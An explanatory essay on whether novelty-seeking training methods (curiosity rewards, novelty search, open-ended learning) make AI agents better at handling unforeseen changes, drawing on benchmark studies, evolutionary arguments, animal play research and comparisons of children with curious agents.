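# Does seeking novelty make artificial agents better at handling the unexpected?

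## What counts as unexpected, and what counts as seeking novelty

In artificial intelligence, novelty seeking is a family of training methods that favour the unfamiliar over steady progress toward one fixed goal. Some of these methods reward an agent for reaching places it has rarely visited. Others breed agents for behaving unlike their predecessors, or keep adding new tasks to the training world. One hope is that such agents will cope better when the world changes in a way nobody planned for. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* that a human engineer usually designs an agent's behaviour around the situations it may encounter, so the agent has little to fall back on in one the engineer did not foresee. Whether novelty seeking solves this problem is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what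 "unexpected", "coping" and "novelty seeking" mean.

### An agent and its training

A robot that delivers parcels in a small town is an example of an agent, because it observes its surroundings, acts, and observes again. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts and receives a number called the reward (say, 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise), and a learning algorithm, rather than an engineer, adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The training distribution is the range of situations the robot meets during this process and how often it meets each one.

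The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, M = ⟨S, A, R, P⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, A is the set of actions, R is the function that assigns rewards, and P is the function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. In this model, R and P stay fixed. If a bridge closes, P changes, because "drive north" no longer leads to the far bank. The robot is now acting in a different process, M′, with a policy that the algorithm tuned to M.

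### Known risks and unlisted events

Rain is a known risk for the robot. The engineer can list it, estimate from weather records that it falls one day in four, and make it rain in a quarter of the training runs. An unknown unknown, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, is an event that nobody has listed, so nobody can assign it a probability. Suppose the town's shops agree overnight to accept parcels only at a shared locker, a change the engineer never considered. Once it has happened, the engineer can list it and train the next version of the robot for it.

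Many papers call an event of this kind a "novelty". DARPA, the American military research agency, used that word in its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), for situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". "Unexpected change" is clearer, because "novelty" also names what a curious agent looks for. But the definition correctly implies that a change is unexpected only relative to somebody's assumptions. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for such changes, gives the example of a mirror-flipped floor plan, which disrupts an agent that relies on a particular layout but may not affect one that steers by measured distances to nearby objects.

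No experiment can therefore contain an unknown unknown in the full sense, because the experimenter had to write it down. An experiment can instead include a stand-in, which is an event that the examiner knows about but neither the agent nor its developers do.

### What coping can mean

When the bridge closes, the robot might take another route at once, with no further learning, which is zero-shot generalisation. It might fail for a week and then recover by learning or revising its plan, which is adaptation. Or it might stop, keep the parcel dry and call the depot, failing at the task without doing serious harm.

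*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, compares robustness with adaptation. Robustness is simple to build because it often takes only more varied training scenarios, but in a complicated world that variety may require more data and computing than anyone can supply. Adaptation does not require anyone to have guessed the kind of change, but the agent performs badly while it learns, and new learning can overwrite old skills. The dissertation gives the example of a commuter whose usual road closes. A commuter who has never tried another route has to search for one almost at random. This illustrates the argument for exploration, which applies to adaptation in particular.

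Few tests give credit for a harmless failure. One exception is a simulated military mission described in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), in which an agent scores 1 for success, 0 for failure, and 0.5 if it correctly detects the change and understands it well enough to justify aborting. Win rates and task rewards, the more common measures, don't distinguish a prudent halt from a crash. That distinction matters for novelty seeking because a robot learns its way around a changed world by exploring it, which can also lead to an accident.

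### Three practices under one name

The first practice called novelty seeking changes what the agent is rewarded for. The engineer adds a curiosity reward, a bonus for encountering what the agent cannot yet predict or has rarely seen, so the delivery robot is rewarded for trying an unfamiliar street even when no parcel goes there. As a result, the robot collects different data than it would without the bonus.

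Novelty search works on a population instead. The designer builds many robots, records what each one did in a few numbers, such as where it ended up, and picks as parents the robots whose numbers are farthest from any recorded before. The robots themselves don't need to be curious. The search will keep a robot that only drives in circles if no earlier robot did that.

In open-ended learning, a program keeps producing new towns that the robot can learn to handle but has not yet mastered, and the robot pursues its ordinary reward in each. Sigaud and colleagues find no consensus on the term in the literature, where one tradition attributes the openness to an environment that keeps producing new problems and another to an agent with motives of its own. Evidence that one of these practices helps is not evidence that the other two do, because they act on different things.

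The most exact definition of open-endedness comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system is open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. The things may be training worlds, policies or inventions; the general word is artifacts. Let the observer study the artifacts up to time t and then predict a later one, number T, and let ℓ(t, T) be the size of the error. Novelty means that there is always something harder to predict further on:

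for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability means that a longer history always helps:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E denotes the average over random outcomes. A television showing random static fails the definition because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static, and what follows never becomes less predictable. Repeatedly switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise restores novelty but removes learnability, because the observer can't use past channels to predict the next one.

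Whether an agent counts as open-ended also depends on the period considered. Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA, an agent trained on an automatically ordered stream of tasks in a simulated 3D world, stayed open-ended for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the network.

This definition doesn't cover how an agent performs after an unexpected change. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, counts as open-ended because its successive policies kept surprising experts who could still learn from them. Yet Hughes and colleagues class it as a narrow system. So we can know that a training process is open-ended without knowing whether the resulting agent can cope with a closed bridge, and any link between the two has to be tested separately.

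### How a surprise gets into a test

The simplest recipe is to train an agent until it performs well, change the rules without notice, and watch. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, built a tool for doing this in small grid worlds of keys, doors and lava, and sorted the possible changes by what happens to the best solution:

- A barrier makes the best solution longer. A door that needed one key now needs two.
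- A shortcut makes it shorter. A locked door now stands open.
- A delta replaces it with another of about the same length. The yellow key stops working and the blue one opens the door.

The type of change affects what a test can reveal about novelty seeking. After a barrier or a delta, the old policy usually fails, so any agent that is still learning gets a signal that something is wrong. After a shortcut, the old policy may work as well as before. An agent that keeps fetching a key for an open door gets the same reward it did before, and only an agent that tries something else discovers that it can do better. *NovelGym* instead sorts changes by their effect on the agent, as detrimental, beneficial or a mere nuisance. Its example of a beneficial change is a chest that appears in a crafting game and holds every ingredient the agent would otherwise have to gather.

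One obvious weakness of a published list of changes is that developers can read it. In its call, DARPA criticised research in which the people building a solution also invent the surprises for it. In its programme, SAIL-ON, some teams wrote programs that generate surprises, others built agents, and a government team handled independent validation. The programme began in November 2019 and was planned to end in 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020); DARPA's page, *SAIL-ON*, now lists it as complete. Participants arranged possible changes in eight levels, which *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events, each with easy, medium and hard cases.

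*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the protocol for one of the test worlds, the board game Monopoly. An agent plays a tournament against three opponents that follow fixed strategies. In the paper's example, the first nine of 40 games follow the normal rules, and something changes from the tenth game on. The agent's developers know neither what will change nor when. The agent may not go offline to retrain, and it must signal when it is confident that a change has occurred. The examiners record how often it wins over the remaining games and toward the end of the tournament. A small change can have a large effect. If Boardwalk, one of the two most expensive streets, gets a colour of its own, a player can build on it without first acquiring the other, and an agent with a general grasp of the game should take advantage of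 this.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports how the team's agent performed in an early independent evaluation. The agent looked one move ahead and scored the resulting position with a formula, which it updated when it observed a new rent or new odds on the dice. It won 76 percent of normal games. After hard changes that introduced new kinds of object or action, it won only 29 percent, while the best competing team won 43 percent. After hard changes to the layout of the board, it won 82 percent, although it correctly flagged the change in only 32 percent of trials. Noticing a change and playing well after it are evidently separate abilities. The win rate also depends on the three inflexible opponents, and it rises when a change hurts them more than the agent.

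A later agent, described in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), did much better. Its evaluation covered more than 60 changes and at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The developers didn't know the changes in advance, and the examiners didn't know the agent's design. The agent computes what the board should look like after each move and compares this with what it sees. If a player with $500 pays a jail fine that should be $50 but is left with $477, the agent tries every possible fine, finds that $23 fits, and plans with that from then on. For speed, the version in the external evaluation used ordinary Python code instead of the original logic program. The agent detected every change without a false alarm, except among hard changes to relations between objects, where it caught 80 percent. Its average win rate by category was 79 to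 98 percent before the changes and 74 to 99 percent after them.

Neither agent owed its results to novelty seeking. Kejriwal and Thomas add that two of the first three teams they evaluated did not use reinforcement learning at all. Careful bookkeeping and planning can therefore be enough to handle undisclosed changes, at least in a game whose rules a programmer can write out in full. It remains unknown how a curious agent would have done, though it might have caught some of the missed changes. One was visible only to a player who owned all the green streets, which are expensive, and the agent could go through a whole test without buying the set. An agent with some motive to try what it rarely does would presumably have found that change more often.

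### Measuring recovery

Three measures describe most of what happens to an agent's performance after a change. The immediate drop is the success rate before the change minus the success rate just after it. *Is Exploration All You Need* (2024) defines steps to recovery as the number of interactions with the changed world before the agent reaches 95 percent of its maximum performance there. Final performance, also called final adaptive performance, is the score after learning has levelled off.

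A recovery time means little without the performance level that counts as recovery. Suppose robots A and B each deliver 90 of every 100 parcels until a bridge closes. A drops to 30, then climbs with further learning and levels off at 80. B drops only to 50 but levels off at 60. If recovery means reaching 95 percent of a robot's own final level, A recovers when it reaches 76, after 40,000 steps, and B when it reaches 57, after 10,000. B has the smaller drop and recovers four times as fast, yet it delivers fewer parcels than A once both level off. If recovery instead means reaching 95 percent of the best final level of any robot, which is 80 here, B never recovers.

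Performance after a change can also mislead when used alone. *Is Exploration All You Need* reports that many of the best performers after a change had done poorly, or had never finished learning, before it. A network that has not settled on a solution has less to unlearn. The paper therefore uses a combined score, the mean of the final performance before the change and the average performance after it up to a common cut-off. Suppose A averages 70 over that later period, and a robot C, which never delivered more than 40 parcels in 100 before the closure, averages 74. C scores higher on performance after the change alone, but on the combined score A gets (90 + 70)/2 = 80 and C gets (40 + 74)/2 = 57.

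Balloch and colleagues trained an ordinary learning agent, with no special means of adapting, for 500,000 steps before making the change of keys described above. The agent's reward took about 300,000 more steps to level off, at 0.8, which was lower than before the change.

Some agents stop learning after deployment and must recover within a single task. For these agents, *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compares success on the original task with success on a changed version. It also includes a version in which the instructions disclose the change but not how to respond to it. If disclosure restores most of the lost performance, the agent mainly had trouble finding out what had changed. If it restores little, the agent could not respond even when told.

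### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a curious robot handles the closed bridge better than a plain one, but during training it drove in forty streets and the plain one in eight. Perhaps curiosity helped, or perhaps any robot that had driven in forty streets would have done as well. To find out, we need a third robot that has the same learning algorithm and trains for the same number of steps in the same forty streets, but follows a timetable instead of seeking novelty. If it does as well as the curious robot, the benefit came from the variety of streets, and novelty seeking was one way to get that variety. Matching only the number of steps tests whether curiosity is a good way to use a fixed amount of training. That may be what an engineer wants to know, but a positive result would not show that seeking novelty taught the robot anything a varied timetable could not.

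*Is Exploration All You Need* compares eleven exploration methods with the same learning algorithm, so differences between learners cannot explain the results. But each method still gathers its own data, so breadth of experience varies with the method. A fair comparison is harder for novelty search and growing worlds, because the rival must receive as many steps as the whole population used, or as many as were used across all the generated worlds, including those the search discarded.

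The other control is that the surprise should come from outside the family of situations used in training. If the robot trained in thousands of random towns with random road closures, a new town with a new closure belongs to the same family, and ordinary generalisation would lead us to expect success there. A seized wheel or the shared parcel locker would fall outside that family. Deciding where a family ends is partly a matter of judgement, and the 2025 dissertation acknowledges that its scheme has no numerical measure of how far a changed environment is from the original. An experimenter can at least state what the training program was able to vary, so that readers can check whether the test fell within that range.

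A surprise becomes a weaker test once it is part of a public benchmark, because developers can generate thousands of similar cases and train on them. Even without such training, if developers build ten agents and publish the one that scores best, the benchmark has influenced their choice. Kejriwal and Thomas call this leak model-selection bias. SAIL-ON kept its main generator hidden for this reason, though its examiners released small sets of used surprises between rounds to help the teams improve.

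Singh and colleagues deliberately trained language-model agents to handle broken assumptions. Their software examines an agent's successful run at a computer's command line, finds an assumption the run relied on (that a certain folder is writable, say), and breaks it while leaving the task solvable. Training built from 4,000 pairs of original and changed tasks improved agents' performance on changed tasks held back for testing, and on a further benchmark. This is useful for anyone who runs such agents, since folders do become read-only. But the agents had practised on the kind of broken assumptions this software produces, so that kind had become a known risk.

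## The argument from evolution and play

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that most work on robust agents covers only known risks of this kind, and that biological evolution shows a way to go further. Two of the authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, invented novelty search, but the paper reports no experiment with that method or any other. Its case is an argument, which runs roughly like this:

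1. Some events that matter to an agent can't be listed in advance, because billions of people and machines keep inventing new things.
2. The usual training methods prepare an agent only for situations that somebody listed, or for close relatives of those situations.
3. Neither bigger networks nor practice at learning removes this limit.
4. Evolution has no list of future situations, yet it has produced organisms that cope with conditions their ancestors never met.
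5. It did so by constantly producing different organisms while events eliminated the ones that failed.
6. Machine learning could do something similar, and its agents might become more robust as a result.

### Two ways to prepare for an open world

Lehman and colleagues call the usual method anticipate-and-train. For example, the makers of a delivery robot collect examples of streets, imagine what could go wrong in them, train one policy on them all until it stops improving, and copy that policy into every robot. They hope the policy generalises to situations they didn't imagine.

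Under the alternative, diversify-and-filter, the company would run many kinds of robot at once. Some carry oversized batteries, some ask passers-by for directions, and some refuse to cross bridges. The company retires the ones that fail and builds variations on the ones that last. When the shops switch to a shared locker, the robots that ask for directions may find out where the parcels go, even though nobody prepared for the change. Lehman and colleagues think that science and market competition work in much the same way, since people try many theories or products and events eliminate most of them.

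Evolution's version depends, in their view, on four conditions that work together. First, the only test is persistence, and it has no end date. Trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years and still died out, after better-adapted species such as early jawed fish drove them into decline. Second, competition and predation push organisms into new ways of life, so variety grows back after each loss. Third, every new way of life changes the surroundings of other species, as when trees with high branches provided food for giraffes, so many of the surprises that organisms face come from other organisms. Fourth, mutation can alter any part of an organism, including how its brain learns and which further mutations are likely to be useful.

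Reinforcement learning usually works under quite different conditions. Its standard objective is the discounted return,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps ahead counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of its full value. A catastrophe that far off has almost no effect on training. Engineers also divide training into separate episodes, so a robot can save a few seconds per delivery by wearing out its motors, and the cost never appears in the score.

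Most evolutionary algorithms don't meet the four conditions either. All candidates compete on one score, and the population soon becomes uniform. Lehman and colleagues are therefore arguing for methods that maintain variety while conditions change, not for evolutionary algorithms in general.

### Mushrooms, meta-learning and scale

Lehman and colleagues use an example about mushrooms to argue that even a large network may not generalise to situations its makers didn't foresee. Suppose an agent has learned to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness, and then finds a new species whose measurements fall between the two groups. The network's boundary runs somewhere through that gap, so it will classify the new species as edible or deadly, although nothing in its training bears on whether this species is poisonous. A sensible forager would leave it alone. Software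 that flags the mushroom as unfamiliar would help, but the agent would still need to know how to respond, which depends on the stakes.

The mushroom example is good, but it fits awkwardly with the proposed remedy. It favours caution in the individual, whereas diversify-and-filter works only if some individuals eat the mushroom, so that the population can learn from their deaths.

Meta-learning has an agent practise on many tasks so that it picks up new ones faster. This seems more direct than seeking novelty, but Lehman and colleagues object that somebody still has to specify the range of tasks. For example, a robot might train in thousands of towns, each with the depot in a different place. In a new town, its best strategy is to drive around until it can tell which kind of town it is in, then use a solution it has already learned. Nothing in this training requires it to learn a new kind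 of skill, such as using a locker.

Lehman and colleagues are right about what the training requires, but an agent may acquire more than that. Language models are trained to predict text, yet they also become able to learn from examples in a prompt. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention this as a form of meta-learning that emerged without anyone designing it. Only experiments can show how far such abilities extend.

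Their case against scale is also partly empirical, and they concede that the failures of large models keep changing. One of their examples is the ARC puzzles, whose designer wanted tasks that call for skills with little support in a model's training data, and which language models had until recently been unable to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the organisers' figure of 95.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. Developers had known the format of the puzzles for years by then, so this score doesn't prove that scale lets models handle unlisted events, but nobody can still cite the puzzles as something large models can't solve.

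The last step of the argument, from evolution to machines, has the least support. Lehman and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet tried to tackle unknown unknowns directly through open-ended learning, or examined whether simulated worlds of evolving creatures produce robustness to them. They credit open-ended methods with some success at generalising beyond the training distribution in particular tasks, but not with generalising to new kinds of change. They were proposing research that could support or undermine the argument.

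### Survivors, extinct lineages and invaders

Some economists would reject the argument's first step. Milton Friedman held that the distinction between risk and uncertainty isn't valid, because we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that a caveman had no basis for estimating the year in which someone would invent the graphics processor, since he lacked the concept of a computer. They add that some policies handle surprises better than others. For example, an aircraft with spare fuel can cope with many kinds of problems that nobody anticipated before take-off.

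The fuel example suggests that this dispute matters less than it might seem. A follower of Friedman could put a 2 percent probability on "some delay I haven't thought of" and load the extra fuel for that reason. But the pilot couldn't use such a catch-all to decide how to respond once the trouble had arrived. The argument requires only that any list an engineer can write is incomplete, which is compatible with Friedman's position.

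A more serious problem with the comparison to evolution is that lineages survive while most of their members die, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Suppose a drought hits 200 unrelated lineages, each with a 2 percent chance of surviving it by luck. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. Someone who sees only the survivor may wrongly conclude that it is good at handling droughts, or unexpected events in general.

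Filtering produces general robustness only if whatever saved a lineage from one surprise also helps with the next. Lehman and colleagues rely on the Lindy effect, the idea that an adaptable solution that has lasted a long time is more likely to keep lasting than an untested one. The fossil record gives this only doubtful support. In *A New Evolutionary Law*, Leigh Van Valen (1973) found that within many groups of organisms, long-established families and genera were about as likely to die out as young ones. Palaeontologists have since disputed how general that pattern is, but the trilobites died out despite having survived for a very long time.

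Lehman and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that evolution has also given individual animals simple rules that work across many unforeseen situations. Toads try to eat small moving things and avoid large ones. Mice fear open spaces. Mammals react to possible predators quickly and with many false alarms, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. This is the most persuasive part of the biological case, since it concerns what one animal can do within its own life. However, these rules are all forms of caution, and none requires the animal to seek out anything new.

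A delivery company couldn't sustain losing robots at the rate animals die in nature, but it could weed out failures in simulation. Lehman and colleagues suggest a version of this in which developers train many different solutions to ordinary tasks, then discard those that fail on odd cases written by people or language models. Somebody still has to think of the odd cases, though, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that training directly on imagined scenarios is still a form of anticipation. Variety does benefit a fleet even if no single robot is especially robust, because hundreds of cars running the same policy can all fail on the same day in the same rare weather.

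Lehman and colleagues' main example of organisms that succeed far from home is the zebra mussel. The mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s, spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. Lehman and colleagues contrast them with a driving policy trained only in the United States, which would probably do badly if it suddenly had to work in Britain. The comparison is biased against the driving policy, because people remember the invaders that spread and rarely hear of the species that arrived and died out.

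Ecologists have tried to count both. Williamson and Fitter (1996), in *The Varying Success of Invaders*, proposed as a rule of thumb that about one in ten introduced species establishes a lasting population. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion Success of Vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found a much higher rate, about half, for freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. Even one in ten would be a respectable rate for a machine in a world its makers never considered. But people often choose animals they expect to thrive, and may release them repeatedly until some survive. The new home may also resemble the old one in the ways that matter. A North American lake has unfamiliar predators and competitors, but it also has cool fresh water and plankton, which are most of what a mussel needs. By the standard for a fair test of surprise, much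 of this is success in familiar kinds of situations.

Birds offer better evidence about why introductions succeed, because naturalists recorded many failures as well as successes. Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005), in *Big Brains, Enhanced Cognition, and Response of Birds to Novel Environments*, analysed more than 600 introductions around the world. Species with large brains for their body size established themselves more often and tended to be more innovative, as judged by how often observers had reported them feeding in new ways. Unlike the mussel evidence, this compares successful introductions with failed ones and points to a behaviour of individual animals. It is still a correlation across species, and innovation differs from novelty seeking. A bird may work out how to open a milk bottle because its usual food has run out, not because it is drawn to unfamiliar objects.

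### Play as training for the unexpected

A species can adapt even as some of its members die, but an individual animal has to survive its own practice. In *Mammalian Play*, Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001) proposed that young mammals play to develop flexible responses for when they suddenly lose control. On this hypothesis, the animal learns more ways to recover from a slip or a fall, and it learns to stay composed under unexpected stress. A playing animal creates its own difficulties. It may relax its movements or take the losing position in a wrestling match, then switch back to movements it controls well. Pellis and colleagues (2014), in *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain*, add that the loss of control takes place in a setting the animal finds rewarding.

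Even if play evolved to prepare animals for mishaps, that supports deliberately exposing agents to mishaps more directly than it supports making them curious. A playing animal may wrestle with the same sibling in the same way many times, so its play need not involve seeking novelty. The engineering equivalent would be a robot that practises being shoved off balance, rather than one that earns a bonus for exploring unfamiliar streets.

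The idea that play prepares animals for the unexpected also has rivals. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* describes one, the motor training hypothesis, which says that play develops muscles, nerves and coordination. Both hypotheses predict that a playful animal will grow up more agile. To tell them apart, a researcher has to show that play helps animals in strange situations in ways that fitness and coordination can't explain.

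The most direct field tests come from Belding's ground squirrels. In *Play behavior and responses to novel situations in juvenile ground squirrels*, Marks, Vizconde and colleagues (2017) put young wild squirrels in an unfamiliar arena. The arena held branches and rocks that a squirrel could use to climb out, and the researchers ended the test after one minute if it hadn't escaped (Nunes, 2023, *Animal-friendly behavioral testing in field studies*). Squirrels that played at intermediate to high rates, in intermediate to long bouts, became bolder over the play period and cut their escape times more than those that played least. The gain did not seem to keep rising with more play, so a minimum amount may be enough.

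Faster escape might just reflect better climbing. Nunes and Monroy Montemayor (2023), in *Multiple benefits of juvenile play*, conclude that play in this species improves general motor skill, exploration, and flexibility in new situations. Body condition could also explain the faster escape. *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels (Spermophilus beldingi)* reports that heavy juveniles played more than light ones, and a well-fed squirrel might do better in the arena whether or not it had played.

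Other tests linked play to greater caution. Shehan (2019), in *Play behavior and the development of boldness and caution*, measured how far away an approaching human was when a squirrel noticed and when it fled. Both distances grew most over the play period in the squirrels that played most. Shehan suggests that the effect of play depends on context, and it would be useful for an animal to be bold in an empty arena and wary of a possible predator. But a hypothesis that could explain either result is supported less by each than one that predicted the difference beforehand.

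At least one part of this picture has experimental support. When researchers disrupted the social play of young Belding's ground squirrels, the squirrels gained less caution than others left alone. Squirrels disturbed when they weren't playing developed normally, so the disturbance itself wasn't to blame. This kind of control, which the correlations lack, makes a causal role for social play more plausible. But the experiment only shows that play contributes to wariness of an approaching human, which resembles threats that squirrels have always faced.

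Research on other mammals is similarly mixed. Sharpe (2005), in *Play Fighting Does Not Affect Subsequent Fighting Success in Wild Meerkats*, found that meerkats that play-fought more when young were no better at winning serious fights later. This counts against the idea that play fighting is rehearsal for combat, but it is weak evidence on whether play prepares animals for the unexpected, because fights with other meerkats are an expected part of a meerkat's life. Fagen and Fagen (2004), in *Juvenile Survival and Benefits of Play Behaviour in Brown Bears*, found that Alaskan cubs that played more were more likely to survive, even after accounting for the cubs' condition and the salmon supply. Survival depends on handling all dangers, including unexpected ones, but it can't show which dangers play helped with. An unnoticed illness could also make a cub both play less and be less likely to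 survive.

Laboratory rats allow cleaner comparisons, since an experimenter can control who plays with whom. In *Brief Periods of Socialization and Later Behavior in the Rat*, Einon, Morgan and Kibbler (1978) report raising young rats alone except for an hour a day with a companion. Rats whose companion played with them later behaved much like rats from ordinary groups, while those whose companion was too drugged to play behaved more like rats raised in isolation. Play, rather than company alone, seems to have made the difference. But isolation harms rats in many ways, and play might repair that harm without making a normally raised animal better at handling surprises.

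Comparisons among mammals give only weak support to the idea that play builds large brains. Larger-brained orders tend to play more, but the relationship disappears among species within an order. These findings therefore can't easily be joined to the ones on birds to argue that play builds large brains, which then equip a species for new places.

### Children and agents in the same game

The psychologist Alison Gopnik explains the unusual length of human childhood in a way that resembles the play hypothesis. In *Childhood as a Solution to Explore–Exploit Tensions* (2020), Gopnik treats childhood as a period in which adults supply food and safety while the child tries things out. Adults who have to find food do better to exploit what already works, but children are free to explore, and what they discover may be useful years later.

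Researchers have tried to compare this exploration directly with that of artificial agents, starting with efforts such as *Exploring exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and Chan, 2020). The fullest comparison so far is *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), in which 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 young adults played Crafter, a simple relative of the building game Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. Players gather food and materials, fight off monsters and make tools, such as a wooden pickaxe for mining coal. Nobody told the participants what to aim for, and the screen showed no score.

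Lidayan and colleagues trained three kinds of agent from scratch on the same game, with 13 agents of each kind and a million steps per agent. NovelD agents received a curiosity reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, and APT agents received one for spreading their time over many different states. The third kind received ordinary rewards for the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. A fourth kind acted at random. The researchers scored all the agents on how many achievements they reached, how far they got along the chains of tools and how much of the map they covered.

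Adults explored furthest and beat both kinds of curious agent on every measure. NovelD did about as well as the children except in covering the map, while APT did worse than the children on most measures. The random agents came last almost everywhere, so the curiosity rewards did help. Children took an average of just over 1,300 actions and adults just over 2,700, but Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, report that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as the humans to reach similar performance. The humans also brought a lifetime of experience, so they already knew that axes cut trees and that monsters are worth avoiding.

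To find out what drives good exploration, the researchers calculated three quantities from each player's record:

- Entropy measures how evenly players spread their time over different situations. If p(s) is the share of time in situation s, the entropy is −Σ p(s) log p(s). It is zero for a player who never leaves one situation, and it rises as the player divides the time more evenly among many.
- Information gain rewards actions the player has rarely tried. The total after N tries of an action in a given situation is log(1 + N), so the first try adds 0.69 and the tenth adds only about 0.10.
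- Empowerment measures how much control the player has over what happens next. If four available actions lead reliably to four different results, empowerment is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same result, it is zero.

Among both adults and children, players with higher entropy and empowerment reached more achievements. In the 2026 paper, information gain was associated with progress in adults but not in children, while the preprint, which used the same players, found no association in either group. A likely reason for this weaker link is that players can get a lot of information gain by trying every button on every object, but most of those attempts do nothing in Crafter. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children may have a poorer sense of which attempts are likely to work.

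Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. This suggests that the unfamiliar is a useful guide for agents early on, and that control over the world becomes a better one later. But these are correlations, and a skilled player would end up with more control over the game whatever motivated their exploration. Lidayan and colleagues didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, because calculating it takes too much computation at that scale, and they didn't test language models.

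They also kept the recipes, monsters and controls the same throughout, although each death put the player on a new map. The study therefore measures how well people and agents discover an unfamiliar world, not how well they recover after that world changes. A follow-up could easily test recovery, for instance by making pickaxes require stone instead of wood after the first 20 minutes. Until somebody does this, we don't know whether the players who explored most would also adapt fastest.

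The comparison also does not separate the effect of exploring from the effect of the evidence it produces. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) has the same problem. It reports that adults were much better at discovering rules with two joint causes when they could choose their own tests. Most earlier experiments had people watch a limited set of demonstrations, so the active participants may have done better partly because they saw more evidence. Some language models came close to human accuracy on the same task, though they often explored less efficiently.

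*Children Are More Exploratory and Learn More Than Adults in an Approach-Avoid Task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2022) separated the effect of the evidence people gather from the effect of their age. Each option in the task could bring a reward or a loss, and anyone who avoided everything that resembled an earlier loss would never find out which of those options were good. Children explored more than adults, although they also expected exploring to lead to losses, and they learned the true rule better. Adults who were shown the kind of evidence children had gathered learned like children, and children who were shown the adults' kind learned like adults.

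## Selecting agents for being different

Novelty search turns the "diversify" half of diversify-and-filter into a short algorithm. Lehman and Stanley introduced it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) to solve what they call deceptive problems, in which rewarding progress toward the goal leads the search astray. This was a narrower purpose than robustness. In a maze, for example, a robot scored on its closeness to the exit does well in a dead end that stops just short of it. The real route may begin by leading away from the exit, so a robot that sets out on it scores worse.

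### One round in a deceptive maze

The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor. For the maze, this is two numbers, the coordinates of the place where the robot stands when its time runs out. The software also keeps an archive, a permanent list of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. For each new robot x, it finds the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population, and averages the distances to them:

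ρ(x) = (1/k) [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest behaviour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. Robots with a high ρ become parents, and their children carry randomly altered copies of their neural networks.

Suppose the start is at (0, 0) and the exit is at (0, 10). A corridor runs north from the start to a wall at (0, 8), while the open route begins to the east. Earlier robots ended at (0, 8), (0, 7), (0, 3), (2, 0) and (1, 0). Three new robots finish their runs. To keep the sums short, k is 2.

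| Robot | Where it ends | Distance to exit | Two nearest behaviours | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 8), the dead end | 2 | 0 and 1 away | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 5), the same corridor | 5 | 2 and 2 away | 2 |
| C | (6, 0), the eastern passage | 11.7 | 4 and 5 away | 4.5 |

A search that rewards closeness to the exit would breed from A, while novelty search breeds from C. If the threshold for entering the archive is 3, only C gets in. A child of C that stops at the same spot then scores (0 + 4)/2 = 2, while one that turns the corner and reaches (6, 3) scores (3 + 5)/2 = 4. The score doesn't depend on where the exit is, but it still moves the search along the open route because repeating an old result now scores lower than reaching a new place.

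Lehman and Stanley used k = 15 and simulated robots with six distance sensors and a rough compass pointing toward the exit. In 39 of 40 runs in the harder of their two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in three runs, and choosing parents at random succeeded in four. In the easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while rewarding closeness needed about 56,000.

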